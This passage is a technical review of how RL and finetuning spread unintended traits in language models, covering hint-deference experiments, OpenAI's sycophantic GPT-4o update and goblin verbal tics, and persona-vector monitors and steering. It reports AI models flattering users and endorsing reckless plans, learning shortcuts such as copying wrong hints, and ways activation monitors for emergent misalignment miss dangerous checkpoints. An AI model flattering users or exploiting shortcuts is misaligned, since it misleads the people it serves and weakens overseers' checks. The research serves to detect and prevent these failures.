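
The derivation assumes that the old model could produce every reply that the new one can. This holds when researchers sample from the model's full distribution. It can fail if the sampler excludes unlikely tokens, as it probably did in the number-list run where "cat" hardly appeared for a thousand steps.

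### Same reward, opposite changes

Soubki and colleagues first used a simulated model small enough to calculate every probability. It has 512 prompts with 16 possible replies each. Every reply has a hidden quality that sets its chance of earning a reward, and may also have a trait that does not affect the reward. The researchers varied how strongly the trait correlated with quality.

Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when good replies tended to have it and less common when bad replies did. The rewards were identical in every version, so only the trait's association with quality explains the difference. This result is the closest match to Belyaev's foxes, because the trait itself did not affect the reward.

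### Training with hints

For the hint experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with LoRA and a simplified form of GRPO. One example question asks for (36 + 22) × 6 and offers four answers labelled A to D. The prompt also includes a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The model has to reply with one letter and can use at most 16 tokens, which leaves little room to work through the problem. The correct letter earns a reward of 1 and any other reply earns 0, regardless of the hint.

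The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. A control had no hints. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight replies per question, or 1,600 questions and 12,800 replies in total. The researchers did three runs per condition and used the same three sets of questions in every condition.

Counting how often the model agrees with wrong hints would be misleading, because a model that always answers B agrees whenever the hint is B. The researchers therefore tested each of 512 questions with two different wrong hints, h and h′, and measured how much the choice of hint changed the answer:

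$$D = \text{average of } \big[\,p(\text{answer } h \mid \text{hint } h) - p(\text{answer } h \mid \text{hint } h')\,\big]$$

If a model answers B 90% of the time when the hint is B and 4% of the time when the hint is A, D is 0.86 for that question. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1. The test hints were worded differently from the training hints.

The results can be compared with the rewards a model would get if it couldn't do the arithmetic at all and either copied the hint or guessed among the other three letters.

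| Correct hints in training | Average reward for copying | Average reward for guessing another letter | Effect of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | Near zero |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | Near zero |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 | Followed almost always |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.08 | Followed almost always |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.03 | Followed almost always |

With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time contains no information, so copying it is no better than guessing. At 50%, copying earns three times as much reward on average as guessing another letter. The effect was also near zero in the control without training hints.

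The 10% condition is more surprising, because a hint that is usually wrong is still useful. Avoiding the suggested letter would raise a model's accuracy from 25% to 30%, and D would be about −0.33. The models did not learn to do this, perhaps because the gain was too small to have much effect in 100 updates.

Copying a hint earns more reward if the hint is right more often than the model would be without it. A model that could solve 95% of the questions would have little reason to copy hints that are right 90% of the time. The experiment used a very small model and gave it almost no room to work through a question, so a larger model that can reason before it answers might become much less deferential.

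Once copying is common, GRPO also has less chance to correct it. If each reply has a 5% chance of departing from the hint, then in about two-thirds of groups all eight replies copy it. Those replies earn the same reward as each other, whether the hint is right or wrong, so their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The model would then get little further training on the arithmetic.

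### When the reward points the other way

Every hint in the test is wrong, so a reply that follows the hint never gives the correct answer. On these questions, the covariance between following the hint and the reward would be negative or zero. Following the hint still became more common because the updates came from training questions where doing so was often rewarded. A model that can't do the arithmetic can't tell right hints from wrong ones, so training it to follow the right ones also makes it follow the wrong ones.

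The covariance in the Price equation gives the correct sign because it uses the weights that training produced, not the rewards. The RL section's rule that an unscored trait changes according to its covariance with the reward therefore refers to the covariance on training prompts. How far the change carries over to other prompts depends on how similarly the model processes the two sets of prompts.

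This experiment matches the foxes less closely than the simulation does. Floppy ears did not make a fox tamer, whereas the model often found the correct answer by copying the hint. Soubki and colleagues distinguish hitchhiking from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward. The reward here had no flaw, since the model received it only for correct answers, but the prompts contained a shortcut. "Learned shortcut" would describe the result equally well.

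They also propose hitchhiking as a possible cause of emergent misalignment. None of their experiments tests this, because they measured only deference to hints and internal features, not broad harmful behaviour.

### How much the close match means

The researchers saved a checkpoint after every update, sampled 1,024 replies from it for each version of the test prompts, and computed the probability of the same replies under the next checkpoint. This gave them the weights and the covariance for each update. They added up these estimates over the run and compared the total with separate samples drawn every five updates. By the end, the average difference was less than 0.033 in every condition.

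This comparison tests whether the sampling and calculations work, not whether a theory of training is correct, because for a trait that depends only on the text, the covariance equals the change in trait level by definition, whatever caused the update. In the simulation, the final error was at most 0.0052 when the researchers used at least 64 samples per update, which suggests that most of the error in such estimates is sampling noise.

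The formal definition of hitchhiking has a similar weakness. It requires that the reward does not explicitly target the trait and that the covariance, averaged over the run, is not zero. For a trait with fixed scores, that average is the total change in trait level divided by the number of updates, so an untargeted trait that drifted up by chance would count as a hitchhiker even if it had no connection to the reward. The differences between the hint conditions are much better evidence of a connection.

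The method can still help detect small changes. If a trait rises from 20% to 21% in one update, sampling 512 fresh replies from each checkpoint gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the measured change, which is too large to detect the rise reliably. Computing the probabilities of one set of 512 replies under both checkpoints would reduce the error to about 0.5 points if the weights have a standard deviation of 0.3 and their variation is unrelated to the trait. The weights have roughly that spread in the later updates of the researchers' next experiment. A developer can also use one set of weights to track many traits. However, if none of the sampled replies shows a trait, its estimated covariance is zero, so the method can miss the early growth of a rare trait.

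### Features inside the model

The same calculation works for traits that can't be read from the text. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K with GRPO and tracked features of its hidden states. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Their autoencoder has 32,768 features, with at most 100 active at any token. A reply's trait score is the highest activation of a given feature across the reply's tokens.

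Before training, they chose five features that were more active in correct replies, five that were more active in wrong ones and five with almost no correlation with correctness. They then trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, so training could not change the score of a given text. Each run lasted 20 updates, with 32 questions and eight replies per question.

Features associated with correct replies generally became more active, and those associated with wrong replies became less active. The control features mostly stayed near their starting levels. All the features levelled off around steps 3 to 5, but accuracy on the training questions kept improving. It averaged 16.3% over the first three batches and 62.9% over the last three. An auditor looking only at these features would have seen little change during much of the learning.

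The early changes may partly reflect the format of the replies. The model had not been finetuned to follow instructions, so the researchers put four solved problems before each question. The grading program used the last number after "Answer:" in the reply, so a model that solved the problem correctly and then invented and answered another one would get no reward. Learning to stop after the first answer would quickly raise accuracy and could change many features at once, while the arithmetic improved more slowly. Plotting reply length for each checkpoint would help test this explanation.

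#### When the same text gets a different score

In another version, the researchers trained every layer, which made transmission matter. Over the first three updates, replies that activated one feature previously associated with correct answers became more common, which added about 0.10 to the feature's average score. But the feature also became less active on the same replies, which subtracted about 0.15, so the overall score fell by 0.05. The pattern was the same in all three runs, and measuring only the total would have hidden it.

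The average size of transmission was 55% of the average observed change for the five features associated with correct answers, compared with 2% for those associated with wrong answers.

These estimates are less reliable because they compare checkpoints up to three updates apart. Over several updates, small changes per token can add up until a few replies dominate the average. For the first three updates, the 512 sampled replies were equivalent to only about 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. The researchers therefore sampled new replies from both checkpoints and measured the two changes directly. These measurements confirmed the opposing changes but differed from some of the other estimates. In one run, the selection effect for one control feature was estimated at −0.05 but measured at −0.14. Saving a checkpoint after every update would largely avoid this problem.

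### Forecasting needs more than the equation

The Price equation explains a change only after it has happened, because calculating the weights requires the next checkpoint. A developer who has that checkpoint can already measure the trait. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a forecast would need an additional rule for how the weights develop.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how fast a behaviour changes during RL with a rule borrowed from population genetics. It measures the behaviour's prevalence at the end of SFT and its advantage, which is how far its reward is above average, from a few dozen groups of scored replies. The expected change per batch is the product of these two numbers and a constant that depends on the training method. At the start of RL, a behaviour with a prevalence of 2% and an advantage of 1 should therefore change as fast as one with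 a prevalence of 20% and an advantage of 0.1.

The report fits the constant on one completed run and compares predicted with actual reward gains across 318 runs. It finds that this method predicts changes in behaviour more accurately than prevalence after SFT alone does. But the comparison covers parts of the reward that target particular principles, so it is less informative about traits the reward does not score.

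A forecast from the first step can also fail if a behaviour's advantage changes during training. If hints are right half the time, copying them raises the reward of a model that gets 30% of the questions right by itself, but would lower it if the model's own accuracy rose to 80%. The forecast would be wrong after this reversal unless it also accounted for the improvement in arithmetic.

RL may also fail to teach a behaviour that the model almost never tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies agents that need to switch to a new action after their own failures. Whether RL teaches them to switch depends on how many groups of attempts are expected to contain a success with the new action. If one attempt in 1,000 is such a success, about 13 of 1,600 groups of eight would contain one. At one in 100,000, the expected number of groups is about 0.1, so RL would probably have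 nothing to reinforce.

The researchers fitted their rule to 13 training recipes. The rule predicted the result of a left-out recipe if its settings were between those of the others, but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. They couldn't test it with RL on a real pretrained language model because the one they tried did not play whole games reliably.

### Which pressure caused the change?

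A positive covariance doesn't identify the cause of a change. Copying might increase because hints are useful, as a side effect of training on other questions, or by chance, and the Price equation would give the same result in each case.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this problem. The post, dated 3 December, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to help find what makes misaligned traits spread, so that developers can address the cause. This goal is broader than that of Soubki, whose equation separates changes in how often replies occur from changes in their scores but does not explain why particular replies gained probability. The researchers report that they verified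 the framework across RL pipelines and models.

Apollo Research says that discussion of how traits change currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would let researchers compare and test them. One such argument, the "behavioral selection model" from Redwood Research, predicts that training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that the resulting behaviour causes training to select that pattern, and that a language model's prior tendencies also affect the outcome. When hints are right 90% of the time, a model could earn rewards either by doing the arithmetic or by copying the user. The argument explains why training could favour either behaviour, but not how strong a prior tendency towards arithmetic would have to be to prevent copying.

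The most convincing test of any such decomposition would be to remove one pressure and check whether the trait changes by the predicted amount. The hint experiment is a simple version of this test. Lowering the accuracy of the hints to 25% removed the reward for copying them, and the deference did not develop.

Knowing the cause also matters for choosing a remedy. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply shows an unwanted trait, but have not tested this. Suppose the penalty applies only to copying wrong hints. For a model that can't do the arithmetic, copying and guessing another letter earn the same average reward if the penalty is

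$$\lambda = \frac{p}{1-p} - \frac{1}{3}$$

where p is the share of correct hints. This is 0.67 when half the hints are right, but 8.67 when 90% are, or almost nine times the reward for a correct answer.

Even a penalty that large might not work with GRPO, because dividing by each group's standard deviation removes most of the effect of the penalty's size. If hints are right 90% of the time, about nine groups in ten would still favour copying. Making the training hints less reliable would address the cause more directly, but this is harder with real conversations, in which users are often right.

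## Flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5: style habits that reached users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated version that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

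### Why the tests missed the flattery

OpenAI first blamed the flattery on its focus on short-term feedback, in a short post called *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added an RL reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also says that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies.

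Changes that are harmless on their own could together make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 0.5 lower than a plain one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.2 towards flattery. With any one change, flattery is still at a disadvantage of 0.3, but with all three it has an advantage of 0.1. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and did not publish the real weights or say what happened when it removed one change at a time. It also gave no measurements from checkpoints, so how quickly the flattery emerged in training is unknown.

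Before launch, the updated model did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. But OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures. If those ratings favour flattery, a model trained on them will look better in the test because it flatters users.

Users may also prefer a flattering model. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Cheng and others with 2,405 participants. Advice that validated participants made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it.

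Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mainly about its tone and style, and they did not explicitly report flattery. None of the tests required for a launch measured flattery. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good test results, and it went with the test results and launched the update.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and block launches over problems with personality, deception or reliability, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to trying models early, and announce even subtle updates.

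### From a few goblins to a pattern

The second habit was much less harmful and took OpenAI longer to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "sensible little goblin" and "Tragic little digital swamp creature".

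OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked that the check include both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the level alarming at the time.

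The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a connection to "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Each personality worked by adding a system prompt, and Nerdy's described a playful mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per reply with Nerdy as without it.

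This concentration doesn't show that training on the Nerdy personality caused the habit, because a prompt that asks for playful language would make almost any model mention goblins more often. OpenAI therefore looked at the training itself.

### The reward audit

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies from RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the replies with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

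Comparing replies to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins just appeared in easier or more playful tasks. But a reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness rather than the word. The word would still spread, because an update favours whatever traits occur together with reward. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the reply again. If the score hardly changed, another playful word could take the place of goblins even after the preference for them was removed from the reward.

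The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, which could be 16 out of 21 or 160 out of 210. A reward with no preference would favour the creature words in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time. If OpenAI had checked dozens of rewards and picked the most suspicious one, 16 of 21 would be modest evidence, whereas 160 of 210 would be overwhelming.

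### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The audit explains why the habit grew under the Nerdy prompt, but the model received the Nerdy reward only when that prompt was present. To see whether the habit was spreading beyond the prompt, OpenAI tracked mentions with and without it throughout training. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

For a rare word, an equal proportional rise means an equal rise in log-odds. In terms of Ren and Sutherland's formula, training on Nerdy prompts therefore raised the word's log-odds almost as much on other prompts, as if the model treated the two kinds of prompt as nearly the same. How often users see goblins can still differ greatly. If the rate rises tenfold in both cases, it might go from 0.5% to 5% of replies with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it.

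Figures from ChatGPT's users are hard to reconcile with an equal rise. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports numbers from an OpenAI chart comparing mentions of "goblin" in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 by personality.

| Personality | Change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Rate in GPT-5.4 as a multiple of GPT-5.2's |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
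| Default | +64% | 1.6 |

Mentions fell under the Efficient and Professional personalities. They rose under the default personality, but about an eighth as much as under Nerdy on a logarithmic scale. The spread also seems to depend on similarity of style, with the playful personalities most affected.

Both findings could be correct. OpenAI does not say which model's training it tracked, and two released models differ in much more than one reward. Later training might have suppressed goblins in ordinary replies, or the users of each personality might have asked about different things. Rates at each checkpoint and the number of replies sampled would help resolve this, but the post gives neither in its text.

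#### A controlled test on small models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained the same habit into Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using SFT rather than RL. They collected replies to general user questions and kept only those that mentioned a goblin. They then finetuned a separate model under each of 15 system prompts, including the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of 32, which took at most about 280 steps.

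After training under the nerdy prompt, the model mentioned goblins mainly with that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points above the average with other prompts. The gap was smaller when Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." That model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies with its training prompt and 39.4% with others.

They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its replies under every prompt. A trained habit would then spread widely if its training prompt evokes something close to that default. Across four habits, including flattery, they measured how far the model's internal state under each training prompt was from its state with no system prompt. For Qwen3-4B, this distance had a correlation of 0.72 with how narrowly the habit was confined to its training prompt.

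Earlier training also mattered. The next table gives average rates for three system prompts used in a second stage of training.

| Goblin training | Mentions with the second-stage prompt | Mentions with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second-stage prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then second-stage prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training a fresh model under a specific prompt had almost no effect under other prompts. The same training raised mentions under other prompts by more than 20 points in a model that had already learned the habit without a system prompt.

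These results make it less likely that a reward given only under the Nerdy prompt would be enough to spread goblins widely. But they don't contradict OpenAI's tracking, because 0.4% could be a large proportional rise from near zero. RL might also spread a habit differently from SFT, and OpenAI's models are far larger.

### How replies became training data

OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop strengthened the habit. The Nerdy reward favoured playful replies, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often during RL. OpenAI then used some of the model's replies as examples for SFT, which made the word even more likely. When the company searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

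Training a model on its own replies strengthens a habit only if something makes the habit more common in the next training data than it was in the model's output. Otherwise, updates on the model's unselected replies to the same prompts mostly cancel.

Selection is one possible explanation. Suppose developers keep only high-scoring replies, and a reply that mentions a goblin is 1.5 times as likely as others to be kept. After five rounds of selection and training, the share of replies that mention goblins would grow from 0.1% to nearly 0.8%.

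Removing the system prompt from training data could spread the habit faster. Suppose 10% of replies mention goblins with the Nerdy prompt and 0.1% without it. If Nerdy replies make up 5% of an SFT dataset and the developers have removed their system prompt, about 0.6% of the examples mention goblins. By the balancing argument for mixed data, training on them would move the ordinary rate from 0.1% towards 0.6%. The model would also have learned the habit without a special prompt. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, later persona training spread the habit when the model had learned it this way.

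OpenAI does not say how it selected the replies, whether it kept their prompts or what share of the data contained creature words. It also describes the loop partly as a general possibility. The examples in GPT-5.5's data show that the path existed, but measuring its effect would require a control run on the same data without those examples.

### The fixes and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The change removed the prompt that had elicited most of the mentions but left the model's weights the same. For later training, the company removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out examples with creature words. Its search had also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

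GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even when OpenAI left Nerdy replies out of the comparison. This is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the prompt, although OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of the SFT data and the reward.

As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless clearly relevant. According to Mother Jones, Wired reported on the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

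Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy during training. While the model learned to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", they penalised it for changing its replies when it had no system prompt. In Qwen3-4B, mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, and mentions under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. A developer could use this method to train a playful personality without making every other reply playful, and would not need to know in advance that goblin mentions would spread.

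The habit continued after OpenAI's post. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (5 May 2026) quotes a long conversation about a presentation, in which ChatGPT wrote "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." and several similar lines. One conversation can't show how common the habit was, and a model that has used a phrase once is more likely to repeat it, because its earlier replies become part of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found complaints about dense wording in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. They looked for evidence up to 1 October and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models, so it is unclear whether filtering the data and correcting the reward ended the habit.

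### What outsiders could check

Nobody outside OpenAI has reproduced the audit or the tracking, which would require OpenAI's rewards and checkpoints. The rise itself has some independent support. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written before OpenAI's explanation, cites evidence from traffic on LM Arena, a site where users compare models.

The post also describes a small test of models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with ten samples per prompt. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. The post takes this as evidence against RL as the cause. That conclusion is too strong, because zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, and the habit mostly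 appeared in metaphors in playful or technical conversation, which a question about favourite words may not measure.

### What a word count would catch

Counting "goblin" in replies from each checkpoint would probably have shown the rise during training, with enough replies. If one reply in 10,000 mentions a goblin and the rate then rises by 175%, a developer would need about 49,000 replies from each model to detect the change at two standard errors. A typical test set is far too small for this, but ChatGPT's traffic is more than enough. Sampling with the Nerdy prompt would require fewer replies, because the word is more common there. The log-probability of "goblin" at fixed places in a set of playful replies could show the change even earlier.

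All of this assumes that someone already knows which word to check. OpenAI checked for goblins in November only because an employee had noticed them. The alternative is to compare the frequency of every word between two checkpoints, but with 50,000 words, a 5% significance test would raise about 2,500 false alarms. A threshold of about five standard errors would remove nearly all of them. With that threshold and the same assumptions as before, detecting the rise in "goblin" would take about 300,000 replies per model. Detecting a 52% rise from the same starting rate, which is how much "gremlin" rose, would take more than two million.

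Developers could also run OpenAI's audit in reverse, before a habit spreads. For each reward, they would look for words that appear more often in high-scoring replies than in low-scoring replies to the same task. For the Nerdy reward, they might have found "goblin" this way even if nobody had suspected it.

Even with a list of unusual words, a person or a model still has to judge which uses are a problem. Wu and colleagues propose reporting both the share of replies that contain a pattern and the share in which an annotator finds it unwarranted. The second share would be low for frogs and high for goblins. They also recommend adjusting for reply length.

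Word counts would have been much less useful for detecting flattery in GPT-4o. Phrases such as "great question" might have become more common, but a model can also endorse a reckless plan in ordinary words. Detecting that requires judging whether the user deserved the agreement, and OpenAI's release process did not test for this.

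## Reading traits from a model's activations during finetuning

A trait shows up in sampled replies only once it is fairly common, but a developer with the weights can also look at the model's activations (hidden states). In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). According to the summary in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they found that the vectors predict and control the personality changes caused by narrow finetuning. Several groups have since rebuilt the vectors and tested them on their own models.

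### Building and using a persona vector

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) write two opposite instructions, such as one to be evil and one to be harmless, and the model answers the same questions under both. If a question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, an evil reply might recommend keeping the cash and returning the empty wallet. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard replies that fall short on either.

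They then record the activations at one layer, average them over the tokens of each remaining reply, and average again over replies. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

To check that the direction controls the trait, they add a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes. This method, called steering, should make the replies more evil.

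The shift of a checkpoint is the distance its activations have moved in this direction since finetuning began. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, run 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and average the activations at the last token before the reply. If this average is h̄ₖ at checkpoint k and h̄₀ before finetuning, the shift is

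$$s_k = \frac{(\bar{h}_k - \bar{h}_0)\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose the activations had only two numbers and v pointed along (0.6, 0.8). A move from (2, 1) to (3, 3) is a change of (1, 2), which would give a shift of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A change of (0.8, −0.6) would give a shift of zero because it is at right angles to v.

A developer can also score training data before finetuning, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues list filtering unsafe data among the vectors' uses. One way to score an example is to run the original model on the training reply and on its own reply to the same prompt, then compare how far the average activations lie along v. If the training reply scores 3.1 and the model's own reply 0.4, the difference of 2.7 suggests that training on this example would push the model towards the trait. Subtracting the model's own score corrects for prompts, such as questions about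 crime, that might score high whatever the answer. This filter could still miss number lists from a biased teacher, because each list looks much like an ordinary one.

### A test on 468 checkpoints

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether shifts in activations can detect emergent misalignment. They finetuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured them every ten steps. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers to Betley's questions were misaligned.

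Their monitor combines the shifts along seven trait directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each model, they fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the misalignment rate from the seven shifts. They fitted it on runs with four datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice, and tested it on runs with three others. For comparison, they rebuilt an "evil" persona vector and fitted a simpler monitor to it.

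| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Shift along the "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. A monitor that used seven directions unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

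But the advantage over the persona vector also depends on using a random forest. With ridge regression, the linear method the researchers used for the persona vector, predictions from the seven traits missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 21.1% of safe ones. They report several methods but highlight the random forest, so its figures may be somewhat optimistic.

Almost half of the test checkpoints were dangerous. Dangerous checkpoints would be rarer in ordinary use, so false alarms would matter more. If only one checkpoint in 100 were dangerous, about one in three of the seven-trait monitor's alarms would be correct, compared with about one in 27 for the persona vector.

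The monitor rarely gave early warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, four had their first alarm before the misalignment rate passed 6%. The alarm came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. The checkpoints were too far apart to show a lead of less than ten steps. All five false alarms were in runs that later became dangerous, so they may have been early warnings too.

#### Harmless training also moves activations

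The researchers also trained models on dangerous or harmless replies to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, harmless training moved the activations 72% as far along the seven directions as dangerous training did. Yet across all four models, misalignment was at most 0.46% after harmless training but 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training. A large shift alone is therefore weak evidence of harm, and a control run helps, as it does for animal preferences. The monitor, which also uses the pattern across the seven traits, gave false alarms on 0.9% of safe checkpoints.

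The monitor also needs suitable training examples. When the researchers fitted it without any of the harmful-advice datasets or the extreme-sports data, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. A monitor fitted on LoRA runs missed about 22% in full finetuning, where the activations made most of their shift within ten steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA. One fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though refitting reduced this to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned before the run, and refitting did not fix this. This is a serious gap for a developer who continues to train a model after an earlier round of harmful data.

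### Adding the vector during training

Persona vectors can also protect a model from picking up an unwanted trait during finetuning. In preventative steering, the developer adds the trait's vector to the activations during finetuning and removes the vector afterwards. This resembles inoculation prompting, with the vector in place of the prompt.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They finetuned the model on moderately or intensely evil replies, then had a judge model score its answers for evil from 0 to 100.

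| Training replies | No protection | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately evil | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Intensely evil | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |

They also tested checkpoints every 50 steps while training on the intensely evil replies. With steering, the score jumped early and then levelled off, whereas with inoculation it rose gradually. Testing only an early checkpoint would therefore have made inoculation look more effective than it was by the end of training.

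Both methods also interfered with a harmless behaviour. When the researchers put the evil replies in capital letters, capitalisation reached 99.4% without either method, 50.8% with steering and 54.8% with inoculation. Stronger settings blocked nearly all of the evil behaviour, but they also blocked the capitals.

The vector's direction matters, because a random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil score in place. Training without steering pushed the activations further along the evil vector, and adding the vector reversed that push. Removing the reversed part of the gradient weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it, so the reversal explains only part of it.

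#### Side effects

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025), by two of the researchers who introduced persona vectors, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 new facts. Finetuning raised the model's accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. Steering during training brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Steering the finished model instead reduced accuracy to 37%. Steering during training hardly affected the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

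A stable MMLU score does not rule out other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) finetuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Same, strongest steering | Hallucination, strongest steering |
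|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering against hallucination affected refusals far more than it affected hallucination. The hallucination data had probably weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have counteracted this. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. In Llama, for example, the HarmBench success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on another test fell. Each result comes from a single run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

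Tang's group suppressed hallucination much less than Chen and Arditi did. This could be because Tang's group steered only one layer and trained on replies designed to produce hallucination, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer and trained on new facts.

### The "toxic persona" feature

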